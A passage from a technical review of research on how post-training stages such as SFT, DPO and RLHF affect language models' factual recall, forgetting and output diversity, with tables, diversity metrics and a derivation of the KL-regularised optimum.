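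They also tried averaging the weights from before and after training, which had worked well for Lin and colleagues, but this did not reliably reduce forgetting. One merged model repeated words and often never reached an answer, perhaps because the two sets of weights had become too different to combine.

### The base model's lead in factual recall

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a tuned model "forgot facts it learned". The evidence comes from a competition in which a language model has to complete facts without looking anything up. For example, it must give the area of a lake or the stock exchanges that list a company. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.684 out of 1, and the tuned version scored 0.568.

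Khalil and Mourad tested the two versions with different systems. They gave the base model unfinished sentences to complete, sampled 64 to 256 continuations per question, and kept answers that recurred. The tuned model answered through its chat interface, with varied instructions and a separate step for checking each candidate. When they ran the base model's system on both versions, the gap shrank from 0.116 to 0.085, so about a quarter of the original gap came from the system around the model.

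A smaller test gives a more direct comparison. Khalil and Mourad took 100 questions about area, tried several wordings, and sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question. They then took the most frequent answer and marked it correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true figure. They also calculated a "ceiling", the share of questions for which at least one sample was correct. No method of choosing among the samples could score higher than that. The last column below is the base model's lead in the full competition when both versions used the same system:

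| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned | Lead in full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |

The tuned Gemma 3 27B did equally badly with either prompt, so the chat format is unlikely to be the cause. The 30-point gap is also too large to be sampling error on 100 questions. The 8-point gaps for Gemma 2 and for Mistral Nemo in chat could be sampling error, particularly as Khalil and Mourad chose the best wording for each model on the same questions they used for scoring. In the full competition, Gemma 2's gap vanished. Post-training therefore doesn't always cause a large loss of recall.

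Khalil and Mourad infer forgetting largely from the ceiling. They reason that if the correct area never appears among the samples, the model has lost it. But 8 to 12 samples are too few to tell a missing answer from a rare one. Suppose the base model gives the right area 20 per cent of the time and one wrong figure more often. The right area will appear at least once in ten samples 89 per cent of the time. If tuning makes the same wrong figure more frequent and cuts the right one to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 40 per cent. The ceiling drops even though the model's most common answer has not changed and it can still produce the right one. It is also unclear which prompt produced the tuned ceilings, since the results table attributes them to chat and the accompanying discussion to the completion prompt.

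A narrower spread of answers can't explain everything, though. Narrowing alone would leave the most frequent answer unchanged, but Gemma 3 27B's most frequent answer was right on 30 fewer questions after tuning. Post-training must have changed which figure the model gave the highest probability. Users get fewer correct answers as a result, but this doesn't prove that the facts are gone from the weights. Better tests would measure the probability of the correct figure, or retrain the model briefly on some lakes and check whether its answers about others recover.

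The losses were also uneven. In the original comparison of the two systems, the base model led by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on venue capacities, but by only 0.012 on shared borders between countries. Tuned models may lose exact figures that appear in few documents more easily than facts that appear in thousands, but both versions scored so well on borders that there was little room for a gap.

Even if Gemma 3 did forget, preference tuning may not be the cause. The tuned checkpoint went through every post-training stage, and Khalil and Mourad compared it only with the base model.

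### Correct claims at each stage of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so researchers can compare them to isolate the effect of the preference stage. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked the 7B Instruct model about 500 varied entities from the WildHalu benchmark and for biographies of 500 people. They used language models to split each answer into claims and check them against Google results or Wikipedia. They called a claim "supported" if the evidence backed it up.

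| Checkpoint | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7 | 6,939 | 77.9% | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 25 | 7,566 | 76.6% | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| RLVR | 29 | 7,235 | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

DPO increased the number of correct claims by 9 per cent on WildHalu and 13 per cent on the biographies. On WildHalu the model seems to have just said more, since unsupported claims also rose, from about 1,970 to 2,310. The biographies are more informative because unsupported claims fell there, from about 10,500 to 6,200, even though the model wrote at greater length about the people it did not refuse to discuss.

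This makes it unlikely that DPO erased a large number of facts, but it doesn't show that the model learned new ones. After DPO, the model refused to describe 200 of the 500 people and wrote more about the rest. That would raise the number of correct claims if it mostly refused to describe people it knew least about. It could also have forgotten some facts while stating others more often. Becker and colleagues did not test the base model in this comparison, so the table would not show any loss during SFT.

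Their other experiments suggest that SFT can produce false statements without erasing knowledge. They trained copies of Qwen 3 4B on answers to the same prompts, but varied how many of the facts in those answers the base model could already recall. When it could recall all of them, 51.8 per cent of the tuned model's biographical claims were supported, against 39.1 per cent when it could recall none. The copy trained on facts the base model could recall refused to describe 214 people, and the copy trained on facts it couldn't recall refused only 4, although both training sets contained 302 refusals. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know apparently teaches it to guess. This could explain some of a tuned model's errors, but not why Gemma 3 stopped giving areas that its base model got right.

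### Why reinforcement learning may forget less than SFT

Several recent experiments suggest that SFT is the more likely cause of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much of the same model's earlier ability survives when it learns a new task by SFT or by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, with dozens of settings. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved much more of the model's performance on unrelated benchmarks.

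To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and answers "4" 60 per cent of the time, "8" 20 per cent and "9" 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "8", so the network can get every answer right by dropping "9" and keeping the other two in proportion, at 75 and 25 per cent. An SFT dataset might instead label every even digit "0", which is also correct, but the network has to change far more to learn it.

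They measured the size of the change as KL( π₀ ‖ π ), where π₀ is the model before the new training and π is the model after it. This is the reverse direction from the RLHF penalty, because it averages over the original model's answers to prompts from the new task rather than the tuned model's. In the digit experiment, this distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. In the language models, where the estimates were noisier, the KL distance accounted for 71 per cent.

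Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would require the smallest change and used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting, but it tends to because someone else wrote the answers, which may be far from anything the model would have produced.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion about the training data, based on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. SFT on MMLU, with answers written by a 70B model, raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without harming performance on the other tasks. With a lower learning rate, SFT did less harm to other tasks but also improved the target task less.

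Some of these losses are surely changes in behaviour. After SFT on a number puzzle, the same Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. The model seems more likely to have begun treating every request as a puzzle than to have forgotten everything it could talk about.

Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model as it currently stands during training. SFT on answers from the model's original version still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues had not used a KL penalty.

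They illustrated their explanation with a simulation that represented a model as two humps of probability, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. SFT drew probability away from the old hump to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning mostly moved the new-task hump to the target. But a model that started with only one hump forgot slightly more with reinforcement learning than with SFT, and even a model with two began to forget with reinforcement learning if the new target was far enough away.

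Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL distance explains forgetting. Across two of their smaller models, its correlation with the amount of forgetting was only 0.52. When Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU, for example, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger KL distance than SFT on its own answers, but less forgetting. KL distance separates reinforcement learning from SFT well, but is less useful for comparing one SFT run with another.

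Both groups used verifiable rewards, so neither tested preference tuning by RLHF. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) also used verifiable rewards in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1B model from scratch and then trained it on mathematics. SFT lowered the model's average score on six other benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged.

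RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, so it may share some of this protection. But its reward model can push every answer towards a different tone, length or level of caution, while a reward for correct sums lets a model phrase its answers as before. InstructGPT learned from its own answers, with a KL penalty, and still lost points on reading comprehension and translation, so on-policy data evidently doesn't prevent every loss when the reward comes from preferences.

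### DPO and forgetting

Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so by this reasoning it should forget roughly as much as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a related method that also learns from pairs of better and worse answers but doesn't use DPO's frozen copy of the starting model. On science questions, it forgot roughly as much as SFT. But the pairs contrasted correct answers with incorrect ones and did not record anyone's preferences.

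Direct comparisons are more favourable to DPO. *CapTrack* (2026) compares SFT and DPO as ways to adapt instruction-tuned models to new subjects, using the same amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings. DPO consistently caused substantially less forgetting. One possible reason is that DPO measures every change against the frozen copy. Another is that the DPO models may have learned less under the same settings, and models that learn less usually forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at equal performance on the new task.

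Developers have seen the same pattern in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a project to keep updating large models with new knowledge, found that SFT could quickly damage general ability even with a broad range of earlier material mixed in. The developers chose DPO to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, partly because it was much less prone to cause forgetting.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a pipeline that adds new facts to a model by further pretraining, then uses DPO to help it recall them. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 7.1 percentage points, of which 6.3 came from the pretraining and only 0.8 from DPO. Half of the DPO data was general preference pairs, included to protect existing abilities. The experiment did not measure how much further the score would have fallen without them.

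## The claim that RLHF destroys diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ, in wording or meaning, when someone samples it repeatedly. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives the same few answers nearly every time. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes, and more than 90 per cent of the results were the same 25 jokes.

Preference tuning does reduce the diversity of a model's output, but so do SFT and the chat template, sometimes by more. People usually blame RLHF for the loss, yet one of the cases that spread the claim involved a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

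### The model that kept choosing 97

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called Janus published a post about text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the tuned model put much of its probability on 97, whereas the older base model spread its probability more widely. Janus attributed the difference to RLHF and put RLHF in the post's title.

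Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and changed the title. OpenAI then published a short description of the training, which was SFT on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the premise that the model was trained with RLHF.

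A 2023 reply tested the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the model did not settle on 97. The reply also compared the two tuned models with their base model on four prompts for a random number. The base model's answers were not consistently the most varied.

The episode doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost diversity, since four prompts about numbers are a very small test. According to an OpenAI researcher, the top-rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies by imitating their answers.

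Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objected that the reply had used the wrong measure, the entropy of the next token. This is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words and low when it favours one. A model can have many plausible words to choose from at every step and still always reach the same kind of ending. OpenAI once over-optimised a model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended at a wedding party however they began. The guests and the jokes might differ each time, so the model's entropy could look normal at every step.

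Gwern suggested comparing the meanings of whole answers instead. The reply's author had already tried this with one of OpenAI's embedding models, but gave up because the model rated similar answers as far apart.

### Four ways to measure variety

Suppose a model gives these four answers to the question "How should I spend Saturday?":

- Go for a long walk in the hills.
- Take a hike up the nearest mountain.
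- Stay in and bake some bread.
- Spend the day at home making a loaf.

The simplest measure counts distinct words and word sequences. These answers share only small words such as "a" and "the", so they would score as highly varied even though they contain just two ideas. Researchers usually divide the count by the number expected in random text of the same length, because longer answers contain more distinct sequences.

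Embedding distance compares meanings. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar answers vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the average, over all pairs of answers, of

1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where

- eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of the two answers;
- cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

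If the two walks had identical vectors, the two loaves did too, and the walks were unrelated to the loaves, two of the six pairs would have a distance of 0 and four would have a distance of 1, giving a score of 0.67.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, or modes:

V = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, after dividing every entry by the number of answers. For the idealised Saturday answers the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, which gives V = 2, one mode for each idea. Sixteen identical answers would give 1. If one of the sixteen were unrelated to the rest, the score would rise only to 1.26.

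Logical diversity depends on whether answers are compatible. A classifier estimates how likely one sentence is to imply or contradict another. The score is near 0 if the answers all imply one another, near 1 if they are logically independent, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. Advice to stay in contradicts advice to climb a mountain, so including both raises the score.

### SFT against RLHF on the same model

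*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that later researchers most often cite for the claim. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used it to train the SFT model further with RLHF.

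They took 500 posts, sampled 16 summaries of each post from each model, and measured diversity in two ways. Per-input diversity is how much the 16 summaries of one post differ, averaged over the posts. Across-input diversity is how much the summaries of different posts differ, with one summary per post.

After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike than after SFT, in both word sequences and embedding distance. Across posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied. Logical diversity did not differ meaningfully, either within a post or across posts. This is not very surprising for summaries of one post, since accurate summaries shouldn't contradict one another, however they are worded.

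Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's preferences were enough to explain the small loss of diversity across posts. They had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output, so the loss seems to come from training the model to maximize reward rather than from the reward model's preferences alone.

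This is good evidence against RLHF, because training began from the same SFT model that served as the comparison. The trends also held in a second model family, OPT, at several sizes, and raising the KL penalty reduced per-input diversity further instead of restoring it. But the comparison didn't include the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. The task was also summarization, where variety matters little because most readers want one good summary. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries more highly.

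The result did not extend to general instruction following. In initial tests on public SFT and RLHF models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that the measures were the problem, because these suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers, which can distort the scores.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) accounts for answer length when measuring diversity in a pipeline that uses DPO. It compares ten answers to each of 300 prompts from four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, mainly by measuring how poorly a language model predicts each new answer given the earlier ones. Diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR. Measures based on word sequences and embedding distance showed the same pattern on a set of answers matched for length. Preference tuning therefore reduces variety in answers to general instructions, at least in this model,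 but so do SFT and RLVR.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured the size of the loss at each stage of Olmo 3 7B. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, arithmetic, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. These are their average changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's score:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
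|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93 |

In the Think branch, SFT caused almost all the loss of diversity. Its SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the model learned to reproduce the narrow range of answers these two tend to give. The Instruct branch's SFT data came from a wider range of sources.

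Instruct's SFT stage began from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the model went through two rounds of SFT. Its diversity fell from 100 to 38 after the first round, rose to 62 after the second, then fell to 39 after DPO and 34 after RLVR. The second round used broader data and restored some of the variety that the first round, on narrow data, had removed. But the experiment didn't test what Instruct's data would have done to the base model directly.

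DPO removed 37 per cent of the remaining variety in Instruct, compared with about 10 per cent in Think. Karouzos and colleagues think this is mainly because a model that SFT has already narrowed has little variety left to lose. The preference data could also have contributed, since Instruct's set was larger and included longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model repetitive. However, these models learned from verifiable rewards, not preferences. They also improved less, solving between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K arithmetic problems on the first attempt, compared with 80 per cent for Instruct and 93 per cent for Think. A model that training has changed less will usually keep more of its original diversity. Training on verifiable rewards can also reduce diversity.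 On GSM8K, Instruct lost the equivalent of 37 per cent of the base model's diversity during the RLVR stage.

Whether tuning reduces diversity depends on the measure. The average number of effective modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models, but the count of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose. On story prompts, Think's wording was more varied than the base model's, with the word-sequence score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more alike in meaning, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's word-sequence score was probably low partly because base models tend to repeat themselves in long continuations.

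### What SFT does without preference tuning

In Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the only further training was SFT, so preference tuning could not have caused the losses directly. They trained six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. Three of the six had been through pretraining only. They measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had a language model mark the answers' quality out of 5. These are the results for the three pretrained models:

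| Model | Stories: overlap before and after | Stories: quality before and after | Short instructions: overlap before and after | Short instructions: quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 |
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 |

The overlap roughly doubled on stories and more than tripled on short instructions. The other three models showed the same pattern, except that Qwen 3 8B's stories overlapped slightly less after SFT. Its starting score was unusually high because its earlier post-training had left it trying to reason step by step before telling a story.

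Klypa and Cherednichenko give two explanations for why SFT reduces diversity. It can teach a model the most common patterns in the examples but neglect the rare ones, and it can erode the variety learned in pretraining. When they gave poorly predicted words more weight in training, OLMo 2's overlap on short instructions fell from 45.0 to 29.0, which supports the first explanation.

The results don't fully separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, though. Alpaca's developers generated its training answers with text-davinci-003, the RLHF model whose answers hadn't converged on 97. A model trained on those answers may inherit some narrowness from text-davinci-003's preference tuning. The same problem affects most modern SFT data, including Olmo 3's, because developers often use answers from post-trained models.

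However, SFT does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of a model's output with that of the data it is supposed to imitate. Some models started out too uniform and others too varied, and fine-tuning could move either kind closer to the data's level of variety. This agrees with the recovery in Olmo 3's Instruct branch. A developer who wants varied output from SFT should probably first check how varied the example answers are.

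### The effect of the chat template

A model can also become less varied without any change to its weights. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with each model's full chat template and without it. For most tasks, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts.

The models usually gave more varied answers to the plain instruction, without the template. In completions of short everyday stories, removing the template raised the average embedding distance from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 0.39 to 0.56 for the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, which had not been through preference tuning. There were a few exceptions, including Tülu's travel recommendations, which were slightly more varied with the template.

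Yun and colleagues then removed parts of the template to find out which ones mattered. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" still limited it. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it, and asking the model to be creative closed only part of the gap on most tasks. They explain that the template appeared with so many assistant-style answers in training that any trace of a dialogue brings back the same style.

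Some of the extra variety came with a loss of quality. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama model with a chat template and tested it with and without the template. Removing it lowered the model's score from 39 to 24 per cent on GSM8K and from 31 to 16 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. A reward model also scored its general answers lower. Without its template, a tuned model may partly return to continuing text as a base model would, and text that ignores the request can easily count as variety.

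The template therefore accounts for some of the measured gap between base and tuned models. Karouzos and colleagues tested one aspect of format by making the Think models skip their written reasoning. Accuracy dropped sharply on hard tasks, but diversity barely changed. They concluded that the collapse in diversity was in the weights rather than the format. However, their test removed only the reasoning, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the assistant format itself.

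### Comparisons that cannot name a stage

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses the term to mean a loss of variety rather than a loss of ability. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1.0 per cent of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5 per cent with the tuned version.

Liu presents this as confirmation that alignment causes the loss. It is good evidence that something in post-training made the answers more alike, but comparing only the first and last models can't show which stage was responsible. Janus originally made the same kind of mistake, correctly observing that text-davinci-002 was less varied than a base model but giving the wrong explanation.

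*Narrative Flattening* (2026) observes that most studies of tuning and creative writing also compare a base model with a single finished model. The size of the loss of diversity in such studies also depends on how it is measured. In Liu's main experiment, the ten answers to a question all fell into one group on 40 per cent of questions when grouped by shared pairs of words, and on 79 per cent when grouped by embeddings.

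Liu's separate test of training stages is more informative. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from zero in the base model to 1.5 per cent after SFT and 4.0 per cent after DPO. The entropy of individual tokens also fell more at DPO than at SFT, so preference tuning narrowed the output more than SFT did in this pipeline. But in Tülu 3, which also uses DPO, only 0.5 per cent of questions had a single group at the end of training. The loss of diversity therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, even at the same stage.

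### Variety among answers worth having

A model that answers an arithmetic problem in ten different ways may be wrong in nine of them. If training removes the wrong answers, the resulting loss of diversity is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this kind of loss from a narrowing of the correct answers. They measured embedding distance over all 16 answers, then over only the correct ones, and compared how far each had fallen from the base model's level.

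The share of the lost variety that came from correct answers varied greatly between tasks. It was less than 10 per cent on the programming test HumanEval, where most of the loss came from programs that didn't work. It was 38 per cent on a second programming test and 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics. On instructions with precise requirements, such as a word limit, it was 83 per cent, so there the tuned models had mostly lost acceptable ways of answering.

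These percentages are approximate. The second measurement requires at least two correct answers to a question, which the base model will produce more often on easy questions than on hard ones. The two models' scores may therefore cover somewhat different sets of questions.

Loss of variety among correct answers can still be a disadvantage in mathematics. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one can improve a model's accuracy. This raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. Think still scored higher, since it got 93 per cent right on the first attempt and the base model only 56. The method does not help when a model's most common answer is wrong, and it made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

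Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that a fair measure of diversity should give no credit for unusable answers. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that each describe an input and let the model decide what to do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results, even if their code differed.

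An invented example shows how this can reverse the usual ranking. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and all 8 do different things. A tuned model also writes 32, of which 28 run, but half of those duplicate others, leaving 14 that do different things. A larger share of the base model's working programs are distinct, but the tuned model has produced more distinct working programs.

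Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. Preference-tuned models wrote less varied code by the usual measures, and their valid programs contained more duplicates than those of SFT models. But they wrote so many more valid programs that they scored higher than both SFT and base models on the combined measure.

The lead over SFT was clear for the final Tülu 3 models. Their last training stage was RLVR, but they did no better on this measure than the DPO checkpoints before them, so preference tuning probably accounts for most of the gain. Across all the models, DPO's lead over SFT on code was small enough to be due to chance. The standard for validity was also low, since a program that returned its input unchanged would pass.

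### Stories and contested questions

Stories have no equivalent of a program that runs, so Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. For each pair of stories they calculated

q₁ · q₂ · (1 − s)

where

- q₁ and q₂ are the judge's marks for the quality of the two stories, from 0 to 1;
- s is its mark for how similar their ideas and themes are, also from 0 to 1.

Preference-tuned models beat SFT models on this score too, and this time so does DPO on its own. Before the adjustment for quality, the same judge rated the preference-tuned models' stories as much more alike than the SFT models' stories. The result therefore depends on how much quality should count. Two polished stories (quality 0.9, similarity 0.6) score 0.32, while two mediocre stories that are much less alike (quality 0.5, similarity 0.2) score only 0.20. Language-model judges also tend to give high marks to the style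 that preference tuning encourages, which could inflate the quality ratings.

Karouzos and colleagues found the same conflict in Olmo 3. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 effective modes, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The finished models' stories still differed in plot, as their logical diversity stayed above 1.

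Someone who asks for one story will probably be better off with the tuned model. The loss of diversity becomes a problem when many people use the same model, or when one person wants 50 plots to choose from. Shypula and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wrote essays with a model's help. The essays were less varied when the model was preference-tuned than when it was a base model, though each writer may have been satisfied with their own essay.

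Questions about values are harder to judge because there is no agreed standard of quality. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, and found that Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's embedding distance. They blame its SFT data, which consists of answers from two models and so can't represent the full range of reasonable views. If they are right, changing the preference stage alone would recover little of this loss.

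The logical measure gave a less clear result. Think's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different opinions or just inconsistency.

A model with low diversity on such questions may still present both sides. If a base model argues for a policy in half its answers and against it in the other half, it will look varied, but each reader sees only one side. A tuned model that sets out both cases every time will look collapsed, even though each reader gets more of the debate. A tuned model that always takes the same side will also look collapsed. To tell these two tuned models apart, researchers would have to record which views appear in the answers, and none of the four measures does that.

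## Why preference training narrows answers and whether that can be prevented

One leading explanation for why preference tuning makes models' answers less diverse is that the training objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The other is that raters tend to prefer familiar text. Both could be true, and each suggests ways to preserve diversity.

### What the objective asks for

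For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Writing r(y) as β · log exp( r(y)/β ) brings both terms under one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ) )

The lower part of the fraction becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its total over all answers, Z. If we call that distribution π\*, the objective equals β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* ). Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. The best possible model is therefore

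π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Each answer starts with the probability it had before RLHF, and the reward multiplies it. DPO has the same ideal solution.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.2 more reward. With β at 0.1, training makes the better answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, which gives it 88 per cent of their combined probability. With β at 0.05, its share rises to 98 per cent. Yet a reward gap of 0.2 means only about 55 per cent of labellers would prefer the better answer. The model would match that split if β were 1, but developers usually set β much lower.

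Without a KL penalty, the ideal model gives the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to work out when the ideal model is varied. They compare any two answers:

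log( π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If two answers start out equally likely, a small reward gap can nearly eliminate the lower-reward one. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term disappears and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as before training. An answer that was nine times as likely as another stays nine times as likely at any β, so RLHF never promotes a rare answer over an equally rewarded common one.

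When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more likely after training. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one 1.0. The formula predicted that the rare answer would become more likely than the common one when β fell below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

"Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes training with a very low β and unequal rewards. It fits less well when rewards are equal, because the ideal model then keeps whatever variety the starting model had among the good answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer's probability reaches zero. That is true of the probabilities, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

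### When training goes further than the formula

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the ideal model would have kept the base model's odds between the two. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that answers narrow because a real network may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. Suppose half of a base model's answers are valid, spread evenly over 16 forms. Training could produce a varied model that still uses all 16 forms but is valid only 95 per cent of the time, or a repetitive model that always gives the same valid answer. The repetitive model earns 0.05 more reward, but its KL divergence from the base model is larger by about 3. With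 β at 0.1, its KL penalty is therefore 0.3 larger, and the varied model scores higher overall. With β at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.03 larger, so the repetitive model scores higher. A model that was both varied and always valid would score higher than either, but training may never reach it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that poor exploration and weak regularisation do not fully explain the collapse among similarly good outcomes, which it traces to the goal of maximising average reward.

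### Raters who prefer familiar text

According to the formula, two equally good jokes should keep their starting odds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice the more familiar joke gets a higher reward, because people tend to like text that is easy to process and fits their expectations. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α · log π₀(y)

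where

- u(y) is how good the answer really is;
- log π₀(y) measures how typical it is, judged by the probability a base model gives it;
- α is the strength of the bias, and is zero if raters don't care about typicality.

Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( u(y)/β )

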